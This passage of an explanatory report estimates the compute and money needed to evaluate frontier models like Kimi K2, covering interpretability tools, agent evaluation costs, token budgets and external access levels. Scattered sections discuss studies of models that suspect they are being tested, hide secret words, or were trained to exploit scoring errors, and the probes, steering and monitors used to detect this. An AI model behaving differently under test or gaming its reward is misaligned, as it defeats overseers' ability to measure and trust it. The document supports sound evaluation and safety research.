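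How much a dictionary's reconstruction error matters depends on the measure. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with their dictionary's reconstructions, the result scored 98.2% on a common measure of fidelity. That score uses deleting the activations altogether as its baseline, which damages the model so much that almost any reconstruction scores well. By the researchers' preferred measure, GPT-4 with the reconstructions predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The missing 1.8% evidently includes much of what makes GPT-4 better than a much weaker model.

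How a dictionary divides up concepts also depends on its size. One entry in a small dictionary may become several narrower ones in a large dictionary, which is called feature splitting. In a related problem, called absorption, the entry for a general concept doesn't activate in some cases where it should, and a more specific entry activates instead. An evaluator who monitored only the general entry would miss those cases. More data doesn't necessarily help. Koriagin and colleagues found that, at two of the three dictionary sizes they checked, absorption got somewhat worse as they added distinct activations to the training data, while reconstruction improved.

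Names can also mislead, because researchers tend to name an entry after the texts that activate it most strongly. One entry in Claude 3 Sonnet became known for the Golden Gate Bridge, but *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, argues that most of the text that activates it has nothing to do with the bridge. Gao and colleagues describe a similar case from earlier work, in which the explanation that an entry responds to any use of "stop" scored well, even though the entry was for "don't stop" and "can't stop".

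McDougall and colleagues say there is no consensus on how to measure how good a dictionary is. They list as open questions how much dictionaries miss, how much that matters in practice, and whether dictionaries do better than simple baselines on real tasks. They also say they have become less excited about research into new designs but remain interested in applying dictionaries to practical problems.

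Better training can reduce some of these faults. Google DeepMind says that Matryoshka training fixed certain flaws in the first Gemma Scope. This method trains the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations both alone and together with the rest, which helps keep the early entries general. McDougall and colleagues still list feature splitting as an unsolved problem and ask whether Matryoshka training resolves it.

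A second reply is that an incomplete dictionary can still be useful. In one *Qwen-Scope* example, a Qwen model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The researchers ranked the dictionary's entries by how active they were on that answer, found one associated with Chinese, and suppressed it. The model then answered in English. They also used entries to detect toxic text and to generate training examples that reduced endless repetition. None of these uses required a full account of the model, and anyone could check the results from its behaviour. Language mixing is an easy case, though, because the researchers already knew what had gone wrong.

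Evaluators often need to show that something is absent, which is harder than showing that it is present. If an entry for deception is active and suppressing it changes what the model does, that is good evidence of deception even if the dictionary leaves out other concepts. If no such entry is active, the model may be honest, the dictionary may lack the concept, or a narrower entry may have absorbed it. Using ten times as much compute to train the dictionary makes a missing concept less likely but doesn't rule it out, and may make absorption more likely.

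An outside group therefore has good reason to start with one layer and a modest dictionary, and to test it on a behaviour the group has trained into a copy of the model. If the group can find the planted behaviour using the dictionary, it has some reason to pay for more layers. If it can't, it has little reason to expect a better result from covering all 61 layers at the same settings, which would cost about 36 times as much.

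## Less costly ways to examine a model's internals

Training a million-entry dictionary on one layer of Kimi K2 takes about 1,700 H100-hours. An evaluator who already has a specific question, such as whether the model can tell a test from ordinary use, may need only one direction in the model's activations, which takes about one H100-hour of arithmetic to find. Models trained to describe activations in words take more compute, but their descriptions can include things the evaluator did not think to ask about.

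| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Kimi K2, H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, 10 million tokens | Labeled texts | A score for one concept | 0.9 |
| Steering vector, tried at five strengths | Two contrasting sets of prompts | A change in behaviour | 1.5 |
| Published dictionary, 10 million tokens | Any text | Strengths of up to a million entries | 1.1 |
| Activation oracle, training | Activations and a question | An answer in words | 40 |
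| Natural language autoencoder, training | One activation | A few short descriptions | 700 |

The first three figures matter less than they seem to, because the evaluator still has to reserve a whole node to hold the model. An hour on a node of eight H200s uses 8 GPU-hours and costs about $16 at $2 per GPU-hour.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier that turns an activation *h* into a score for one concept:

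*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*

For Kimi K2, *w* is a list of 7,168 weights and *b* is a single number. The team gives each text a label *y*, which is +1 if the text shows the concept and −1 if it doesn't, then chooses *w* and *b* to minimise the average of log(1 + e^(−*ys*)). This loss is large when the score *s* has the wrong sign. The language model's own weights don't change.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) trains probes in this way at six layers, from 30% to 90% of the way through a model, with falsehoods as the positive examples. It reports that probes can detect sabotage and also deception the model does not put into words.

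A text has many tokens, so the team also needs a rule for combining their scores. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses the simplest rule, averaging, as a baseline. If the concept shows up on only 20 tokens of a 2,000-token transcript, averaging dilutes its signal a hundredfold. An attention probe instead learns a second list of weights that sets how much each token counts.

#### A worked example

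Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether Kimi K2's activations distinguish tests from ordinary use. The evaluator collects 5,000 transcripts of 2,000 tokens each, half of each kind, or 10 million tokens in total.

1. Running the model on them takes 2 × 32 billion × 10 million = 6.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, or 0.9 H100-hours. At the speed Goodfire reached on Kimi K2 Thinking, one eight-GPU node would finish in 12 minutes.
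2. Storing every activation from one layer takes 143 GB. If the team averages the activations over each transcript as the model runs, it only has to keep 5,000 lists of numbers, or 72 MB. The averages for all 61 layers take 4.4 GB.
3. Training the probe on these averages takes seconds on a laptop.

Loading the model could take as long as running it. Published timings for smaller jobs are similarly short. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) reports that recording activations for about 10,000 samples and training probes on them took 10 to 20 minutes on one A6000, a workstation GPU.

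The labels take no extra work here because the team knows where each transcript came from. To label transcripts for sabotage or deception, someone may have to read them, and at five minutes each, 5,000 would take more than 400 hours. However, *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) argues that a few positive examples can be enough, which helps with behaviour that a model seldom shows.

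The probe in this example has more parameters than there are transcripts, so it can fit the training set almost perfectly even if the labels are random. Only its accuracy on transcripts left out of training is informative, and even that can be misleading, because test prompts tend to be tidier than real requests and the probe may have learned to detect tidiness.

One check is to rewrite the test prompts as ordinary requests and see whether the score falls. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports this check for eleven evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, using a different way of reading the activations. Signs that the model suspected a test became less common or stayed level in all eleven, though some differences were within the noise.

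Probes for truth have a similar weakness. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) concludes that models' internal representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance, so a probe trained on one style of statement may fail on another. A probe also can't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. To test that, the evaluator has to change the activations and observe how the model's output responds.

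### Steering with difference vectors

A steering vector is the average activation on one set of prompts minus the average on a contrasting set. The evaluator adds it to the model's activations as the model writes:

*h*′ = *h* + α‖*h*‖ *v* ÷ ‖*v*‖

Here *v* is the vector and α sets its strength relative to the activation. Computing the vector for Kimi K2 from 1,000 pairs of 500-token prompts takes less than 0.1 H100-hours. Testing it takes more compute because the model has to generate text. A thousand 1,000-token responses at each of five strengths total 5 million tokens, which take 1.4 H100-hours to generate at 1,000 tokens per second per chip.

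Evaluators can use steering to examine how a model would behave if it did not suspect a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe vectors that Anthropic made by comparing a prompt saying the model was being tested with a matched prompt that did not say so. Opus 4.6 generally stayed coherent when steered at a strength of 0.1 in either direction. In the three alignment tests where the model had shown clear signs of suspicion, steering against the vector reduced both the signs of suspicion in its activations and its written remarks about being tested.

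The vector contains every average difference between the two sets of prompts, including differences the evaluator did not intend. A null result is weak evidence because the vector has no effect if its strength is too low and produces nonsense if it is too high. In another experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to change a rhyme that Opus 4.6 appeared to have planned, and succeeded only about half the time.

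Steering software has also had trouble with models spread over several GPUs. In *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026) built a multi-GPU version that ran models of up to 70 billion parameters at 20 to 100 tokens per second. At 100 tokens per second, the 5-million-token test above would take about 14 hours.

### Published dictionaries and lenses

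Applying a million-entry dictionary to Kimi K2's activations increases the computation needed to run the model by about a quarter. The public website Neuronpedia hosts Gemma Scope 2 and other releases, with more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and related data. Evaluators can therefore look up some dictionary entries without running anything.

A dictionary can also simplify a probe. The team finds the entries whose strengths differ most between positive and negative examples and trains the probe on those alone. If the entries have sensible descriptions, the evaluator can see what the probe relies on.

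Few of the largest models have a published dictionary, so evaluators may have to choose a model that has one, and even that dictionary may lack the concept they need. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found this with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers. As a result of this training, the model did things such as adding chocolate to recipes. Their general-purpose dictionary had an entry for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting scoring errors, and it did not reliably help an AI agent find the cause of this behavior.

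A lens is a simpler tool that converts an activation into a ranked list of words. The Jacobian lens does this with one linear map per layer, which researchers estimate by measuring how small changes at that layer affect later ones. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, and released code and fitted lenses. A lens is easy to apply, but it can't show an idea that has no short name in the model's vocabulary.

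### Models that put activations into words

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a LoRA adapter on a copy of the model under study. They inserted recorded activations at placeholder tokens, then added a question. The oracle had to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement was true, describe the hidden instructions behind a conversation, and predict the words before or after the recorded activations. The training data had about a million examples, or 65 million tokens.

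Training an oracle took 10 H100-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 H200-hours for a 70-billion-parameter one. Both figures are about 3.5 times the estimate from the LoRA rule of 4 FLOPs per parameter per token at the standard speed. At the same ratio, training an oracle for Kimi K2 would take about 40 H100-hours, or $80. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) applies a more recent recipe to a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. This recipe feeds in activations from every layer and trains on only 22.6 million tokens.

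Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, although it had not been trained on activations from any fine-tuned model. The best earlier method that used the model's internals named it 4% of the time. On one of three secret-keeping tasks, though, a method that used only prompts did better than the oracle.

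The oracles often give wrong answers without indicating uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could move their own oracles' scores by 10% in either direction. An oracle can also produce a plausible answer from cues in the question, without using the activation.

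#### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in words without needing a question. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, writes the description, and a second, shortened copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude, because without that step some runs began producing garbled text that still gave good reconstructions.

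The reinforcement learning on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took 1.5 days on 16 H100s, or 576 H100-hours, and raised the variance explained from 38% to 71%. Scaled by active parameters, the same training would take about 700 H100-hours for Kimi K2. Memory is the larger problem, because training every parameter of both copies with the original model loaded alongside would take about 26 TB, or the memory of roughly 330 H100s.

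Reading activations is also slow because each one requires generating about 500 tokens of description. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript from Kimi K2 would take 1.4 H100-hours. Describing the 10 million tokens in the probe example would take about 1,400 H100-hours, nearly as much as training a one-layer dictionary.

The evaluator may learn something unexpected in return. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model had represented the user as a Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. That led the researchers to faulty training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in the Haiku 3.5 test, agents with this tool found the hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time without the training data, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. Agents with the tool still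 missed the motive at least 85% of the time, so an audit that finds nothing is a poor basis for clearing a model.

Descriptions can include invented details. An evaluator can check a claimed quotation against the transcript, but not a claim about the model's reasoning. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites Anurin, who found that the released autoencoders mostly summarise their input and rely heavily on made-up quotations. If so, an evaluator would learn little from many descriptions beyond what is already in the transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens and confirming them by another method.

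#### Reusing a trained verbaliser

An evaluator who fine-tunes a model may not need to train a new autoencoder. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that existing autoencoders lost little accuracy on lightly fine-tuned copies. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing verbalisers to twelve models trained to conceal a word, and the verbalisers' descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of positions.

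Reuse may even work across models. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) trained small networks to translate several models' activations into those of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, then used that model's published autoencoder to describe them in words. A classifier given these descriptions was 85% to 94% accurate, compared with 95% on the Qwen model's own activations. If this worked for Kimi K2, the verbaliser would fit on one GPU. However, it might miss concepts that the smaller model lacks, and those could well be the ones an evaluator of a very capable model cares about.

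#### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how models work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that a full explanation has proved difficult, but translating a model's activity into text is proving tractable. The team now favours work that could help safety within 6 to 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their transcripts reveal less. Google DeepMind's team described a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

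Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic has full access to its models and far more compute than outside groups, so outside evaluators with weaker versions of these tools should treat the tools' output as leads to investigate.

### Shared remote access

Most of these methods use a large model for only a few minutes at a time, so many researchers can share one copy. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Northeastern University runs with US government funding, offers shared access to open-weight models. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the service keeps models loaded and accepts jobs as short as a fraction of a second.

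Researchers write their experiments with NNsight, an open-source extension of PyTorch. The code specifies a point in the model and an operation to perform there, such as saving the activation, averaging it or adding a steering vector. NNsight turns these instructions into a graph that NDIF can run inside the shared model (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024, *NNsight and NDIF*). A team can first test its code locally on a small model. In the probe example, the team could compute the averages remotely and download 72 MB instead of 143 GB.

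Access to NDIF is free for researchers and teachers who have a US affiliation or a US collaborator. NDIF also has a website, Workbench, for running experiments without code. In October 2025, it advertised Workbench as a way to explore a 405-billion-parameter model (NDIF, 2025).

NDIF lists modest hardware, with one node of eight H200s and six nodes with four A40s each, an older and smaller GPU. In 16-bit format, a 405-billion-parameter model takes up 810 GB of the H200 node's 1,128 GB of memory. The node could hold the 4-bit Kimi K2 Thinking instead, but not both models at once. Kimi K3 would not fit on the node.

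Sharing also rules out long jobs. Recording the 8 billion tokens for a standard dictionary would occupy the whole H200 node for nearly a week at Goodfire's speed. Hazardous text would also have to pass through someone else's servers, as with Fireworks' training service.

A group with its own node can run NNsight there, or use *vLLM-Lens*, an add-on to vLLM that supports probes, steering and activation oracles on models spread over several nodes. In its developers' tests on a single GPU, vLLM-Lens was 8 to 44 times faster than the alternatives, though they expected a planned version of NNsight to match its speed. It is less flexible than NNsight, and recording anything it doesn't already support requires editing its source code.

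## Running evaluations and experiments at scale

Running Kimi K2 on 10 million tokens to train a probe takes about one H100-hour of arithmetic. An AI agent can use that many tokens in a single attempt at one long task, and an evaluation usually needs hundreds of attempts. The total is a product of four numbers:

Tokens = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × conditions

A condition is one version of the test, such as a particular prompt or set of tools. Doubling all four numbers multiplies the total by sixteen.

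Agents use many tokens per attempt because the program running them resends the whole history to the model at each step. If each of 100 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the final transcript has 100,000 tokens, but the model has received about 5 million. In *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on construction finance, about 97% of all tokens were input for this reason. Servers reduce the work by caching, or storing, the calculations for text they have already processed. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) reports that 78.6% of the input in 24 agent attempts came from a cache.

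### One evaluation, priced two ways

Suppose an evaluator gives an agent 100 tasks and runs each task five times under each of four conditions, which vary whether the agent has internet access and whether it is told that the task is a test. At 10 million tokens per attempt, the 2,000 attempts use 20 billion tokens. In this example, 97% of the tokens are input, and 80% of the input comes from a cache.

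In October 2026, Moonshot listed Kimi K2.6, a later version of the reference model, on its own Kimi service at $0.16 per million tokens of cached input, $0.95 for new input and $4.00 for output.

To run the same evaluation on its own machines, the team needs chips to read the new input and write the output. The lower estimate below uses the standard speeds for Kimi K2, which are 11 million tokens per H100-hour for reading and 1,000 tokens per second for writing. The higher estimate assumes a writing speed of 200 tokens per second and a history that averages 50,000 tokens, a length at which attention nearly triples the arithmetic for reading.

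| | Tokens | API price | H100-hours, short history | H100-hours, long history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 15.5 billion | $2,480 | about 0 | about 0 |
| New input | 3.9 billion | $3,690 | 345 | 1,000 |
| Output | 0.6 billion | $2,400 | 167 | 833 |
| Total | 20 billion | $8,570 | 510 | 1,830 |

The higher estimate is more realistic for agents. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) found that serving Kimi K2.6 with a 256,000-token window cost 5.6 times as much per generated token as with a 16,000-token window, close to the fivefold slowdown assumed here. Reading input may be faster than assumed in the table. *WavePP* (2026) reports about 6,300 input tokens per second per GB300 on Kimi K3. That is 2.6 times the standard speed after adjusting for the chip and the model, but the inputs were only 8,000 tokens long.

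At $2 per H100-hour, 1,830 hours cost about $3,700. At $3.85, the on-demand price that Belcak and colleagues used, they cost about $7,000, which is not much less than the API. One eight-GPU node would take nine and a half days. These estimates assume that the server keeps each history cached while the agent waits for a tool. If it discards the histories, the total rises to more than 5,800 H100-hours.

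The API is therefore usually the sensible choice, unless the evaluator wants to test a fine-tuned copy or record activations during the attempts.

Five attempts per task are enough for an average over 100 tasks but not for a conclusion about any single task. An evaluator needs about 200 attempts in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 20% at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing two conditions this way on The Last Ones, at up to 100 million tokens per attempt, could take 40 billion tokens, twice as many as the whole example.

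### What agent evaluations have cost

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 rollouts with nine models on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). That averages less than $2 per rollout, but a single run of GAIA, a benchmark of questions that agents answer with tools such as a web browser, cost up to $2,829. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects the $40,000 figure and many others.

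Much of the variation in cost comes from the set-up around the model. Hugging Face cites a $22,000 comparison by Exgentic in which agent set-ups differed 33-fold in cost on identical tasks. Spending more doesn't reliably improve the score. On a benchmark of web tasks, one agent reached 40% accuracy for $1,577, and another, using a different model, reached 42% for $171.

The $40,000 paid for one run of each combination of model and benchmark. Hugging Face estimates that eight runs of each would cost about $320,000. Repeating runs matters because agents are inconsistent. On one customer-service benchmark, an agent's success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed in all eight runs.

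Later figures show a wider range. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists June 2026 costs of $64 to $2,270 per pass for three leading models on five benchmarks. By October the upper end was much higher. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models up to three hours on each of 77 tasks, such as repairing a climate analysis or optimising a database. It estimates that the whole suite cost $285 for Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 and $30,581 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest score. Kimi K2.6 used 19.5 million tokens per task and cost $18.70 per task, or about $1,440 in total.

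These are upper estimates because Li and colleagues applied no discount for cached input. A test's rules can affect the cost even more. GPT-6 Astra cost $397 per task in their suite but about $6 in *Video2World* (2026), in which coding agents build interactive worlds from videos. *Video2World* also had a three-hour limit, but it stopped attempts at about $60 and allowed only three submissions. Running nine agents on its 222 tasks cost about $9,700 in API fees, and scoring the results took 286 GPU-hours.

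Grading a model's attempts can cost more than generating them when another model does the grading. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, generating 24 attempts cost $14.36, and grading them once cost between $9.81 and $80.92, depending on the grading software.

#### Where the money goes, and ways to save it

Li and colleagues found that in long evaluations, between 83% and 99% of each model's cost came from tasks it never solved. The third hour accounted for 51% of spending and the first hour for 18%, because later steps re-send a longer history. Stopping after one hour would have saved about four-fifths of the money but missed 42% of the successes. Hunyuan hy4 would also have ranked ninth instead of fourth.

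A more selective method stops only the attempts whose outcome is already predictable. Shi and colleagues did this with a small classifier trained on past agents' transcripts. It removed 13% to 26% of the steps and changed each agent's success rate by one or two percentage points on average. Evaluators of dangerous skills should use this method carefully, because a classifier trained on weaker agents may stop a new model's attempt just before it does something that no earlier model could.

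Using fewer tasks has a similar drawback. Hugging Face reports that researchers have cut the compute for older question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 with little change in how models rank. For agent benchmarks, the best reduction is a factor of 2 to 3.5, which comes from keeping only tasks that past attempts solved 30% to 70% of the time. This method preserves rankings but discards the hardest tasks, which are often the ones that matter for safety.

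Shortening an agent's history saves money without dropping any tasks. Belcak and colleagues had the agent frequently replace its history with summaries and found little or no loss of accuracy on a broad range of long tasks.

### Ability rises with the token budget

An evaluator can also save money by lowering the token limit, but this changes the result. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that success on its suite of narrow hacking tasks rose steadily with the limit. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only with 10 million tokens or more, and some took up to 50 million.

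AISI then compared the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve a task with the time a skilled person would take. The data covered 211 software tasks from METR, attempted by 20 models released between March 2023 and December 2025, and 78 of AISI's own hacking tasks, attempted by 11 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. In both sets, longer human tasks took more tokens, roughly in proportion:

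fewest tokens ∝ (human time)^*a*, with *a* between about 0.7 and 1.0

AISI also gives a rule of thumb: thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. This doesn't quite match an exponent of 1, with which a 40-hour task would take 2,400 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, or millions to tens of millions rather than billions. The Last Ones fits the exponent better, since it takes an expert about 20 hours and no model finished it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

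The estimate for long tasks is uncertain for two reasons. It is based on the successful attempt at each task that used the fewest tokens, so a typical attempt needs more. It also leaves out tasks that no agent solved within the limit, which probably take the most tokens.

#### The controlled experiment

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the budget more systematically in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. The team, led from AISI, ran five benchmarks on six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model attempted each task five times in two conditions, only one of which included feedback on whether each submitted answer was correct. When the history passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarised it and continued.

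The design involved almost 24,000 attempts. If every attempt had used its full token limit, the total would have been about 330 billion tokens, or 16 times the total in the worked example. Most stopped much earlier because the model found the answer or kept repeating itself.

The table compares the upper end of the budgets that other evaluators typically use with the limits in this experiment.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Tested budget, tokens | Average gain, percentage points |
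|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

AISI's summary of this work reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The table starts from the largest budgets already in use. Both can be correct if most of the improvement comes before budgets reach that level.

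The gains on Humanity's Last Exam averaged 15.5 points when the model was told whether its answers were right and 8.3 when it wasn't. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, where an exploit either works or fails, but not for most expert questions.

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens, counting the ten as a success if any was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ten short attempts solved 61% of the questions, compared with 42% for the long one. On the mathematics and software benchmarks, the short attempts did only three to six points better, and only when the total budget was close to the maximum. For agent tasks, an evaluator with limited money should therefore make each attempt long enough before paying for more attempts, although measuring reliability still requires repeats.

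The experiment used one simple agent program, and its FrontierMath result is based on 12 problems. A better program could raise any of the scores, so McFadyen and colleagues present them as lower bounds.

### What a small fixed budget hides

When an agent fails with a small token budget, the evaluator can't tell whether the task was too hard or the tokens ran out. The problem is worst for long tasks. The Last Ones takes about 1.5 million tokens per hour of human work. At that rate, an agent limited to 2.5 million tokens would run out on tasks that take a human longer than about an hour and 40 minutes.

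AISI's measurements fit this rough calculation. AISI estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long humans take on hacking tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, the horizon was roughly 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. The two-hour figure may therefore reflect the token limit more than the models' ability.

A small budget also hides progress, since newer models generally make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI's estimated trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mainly by solving more tasks and solving them more consistently. The newer models used fewer tokens per solved task on only four of the six benchmarks in that analysis.

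Larger budgets don't always improve results. Every model's score on HealthBench levelled off within the usual budget. Hugging Face notes that higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

An evaluator can report results for many token budgets from one set of long attempts. McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens each attempt had used when it first succeeded. The share of attempts that succeeded within *t* tokens is the score for a budget of *t*. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, it is a lower bound on the model's ability. The evaluator still has to run attempts at that budget, and AISI lists predicting the score there from runs with smaller budgets as an open problem.

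### From one run to a research project

A project usually needs much more compute than a single run. Training results vary with the random seed, a number that fixes chance elements such as the order of the examples, so researchers often repeat each run with three or more seeds. They also run ablations, which repeat the experiment with one part removed or changed to see what that part contributes. Earlier trial runs to choose settings, and runs that fail, add to the total.

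A few papers report the compute used for both their published results and the whole project. The most detailed is *PACZERO* (Ertan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters with a method that protects private training data. Reproducing its results takes about 3,600 H100-hours, including 1,930 for the main runs, 920 for learning-rate searches and 480 for ablations. Failed, replaced and exploratory runs brought the project's total to about 8,000 hours, which is 2.2 times the compute needed to reproduce the results and 4.1 times that used for the main runs.

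Most of the other ratios are somewhat lower. *Bayesian Test-Time Inference of Task-Aligned Similarity from Weak Interactive Feedback* (2026) has a ratio of 1.5, with 200 GPU-hours reported and about 300 in all. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026), on reinforcement learning, reports 730 GPU-hours and puts the total at 1.5 to 2 times that. Unreported runs for the original experiments in Schwarzer and Niekum's *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) used about as much compute as the reported ones, a ratio of 2. With failed runs included, *CantoneseLLM v2* used 1.4 times the compute of its successful runs. The exception is *IADR* (2026), on neural networks that simulate moving surfaces, which lists 284 GPU-hours of training runs and more than 2,900 for the project, a ratio above 10.

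The median of these six ratios is about 2, so doubling the planned compute is a reasonable starting point. But the median is weak evidence for a trillion-parameter model, because there are only six cases, the teams chose to disclose their totals, and most of the figures are rounded estimates. The projects also used far smaller models, on which a failed run uses little compute. A team working with Kimi K2 would test its ideas on a small model first, which lowers the ratio, but debugging on a large cluster could raise it.

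Evaluators also need compute to test the models they train. *Athanor* (2026) describes a four-day campaign in which AI agents ran fine-tuning experiments with 3,315 GPU-hours available. Training took 54% of the hours, evaluation 22%, and generating text, mostly for training, 17%. The GPUs were computing only about 75% of the time, partly because jobs took time to start and whole batches had to wait for their longest rollout to finish.

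Suppose an evaluator uses the 5,600 H100-hour reinforcement learning run on Kimi K2 to compare two training recipes, with three seeds each. This takes six runs, or 33,600 H100-hours. Testing the six trained models and the original on the 100 tasks above, in one condition each, adds about 3,200 H100-hours. Doubling the total to allow for trial and failed runs gives about 74,000 H100-hours, or $147,000 at $2 per hour, which is 13 times the cost of a single run.

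## Closed models and the developer's own hardware

A group with $147,000 could rent the chips for the project above if the model has open weights. Rented chips aren't enough for a closed model, because the developer keeps the parameters. Evaluators need the developer's permission to fine-tune the model or record its activations, and have to do so on the developer's machines or in a secure facility that both sides accept. Their own GPUs are still useful for side jobs, such as running a second model to grade answers.

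### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of permission, AL1 to AL3. Each level covers access to the model, information about it and time to test it. The table lists the model access at each level and the jobs it allows.

| Level | Access to the model | Fine-tuning | Interpretability | Large-scale testing |
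|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, written reasoning, versions saved during training, a version trained without refusals | No | No | Yes |
| AL2 | Adds training on the evaluator's data, token probabilities and control of sampling | Supervised | No | Yes, with fewer repeats on some tests |
| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients and training with a custom loss function | Supervised or reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes |

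Token probabilities save compute on short questions. On a multiple-choice test, one pass through the model shows how likely it is to pick each answer, so the evaluator doesn't have to ask the same question 200 times. Token probabilities help much less with agent tasks, where success depends on thousands of tokens and on what the tools return.

None of the levels includes a copy of the weights. Even at AL3, evaluators could work on site or through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Developers had already offered parts of AL2, including supervised fine-tuning, but Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet tried AL3 access on a closed model.

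### What the EU Code says about resources

The taxonomy is meant to make the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI more specific. The European Commission published the Code in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act. The Code is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, but developers that sign it agree to give evaluators "adequate" access, which can include activations and gradients "as appropriate". Charnock and colleagues think AL1 is the least access a signatory can offer, but acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation.

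The Code also covers resources, and its rules apply to outside evaluators as well as the developer's own teams:

- Compute budgets must be adequate, with room for long runs, parallel runs and repeats.
- Staffing must be adequate, though a developer may take an outside evaluator's word for this.
- Engineering support must be adequate, including help to find bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is.
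- Evaluators must have time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most of them.

Twenty business days is about four weeks, or 672 hours. In that time, one eight-GPU node provides about 5,400 GPU-hours, slightly less than the 5,600 H100-hours that the reinforcement learning example on Kimi K2 takes. The whole 74,000-hour project would need about 110 H100s running continuously. Evaluators have often had much less time. Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less.

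The Code gives no number of GPU-hours. Its most useful guide is the rule that elicitation should at least match what the relevant misusers could do. If those misusers could spend $1 million on chips, a matching test would need about 740 H100s for the four weeks. A developer could argue for a much smaller figure by assuming that misusers have less to spend.

Signatories don't have to use outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already judged safe, or if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds nobody qualified.

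### METR's review of the gpt-oss training

An outside group can also leave the training to the developer and review how it was done. In 2025, METR reviewed OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss, in which OpenAI trained versions of the model for biology and hacking. OpenAI also asked SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to check the method. OpenAI concluded that even these versions stayed below the "High" risk level in its safety framework.

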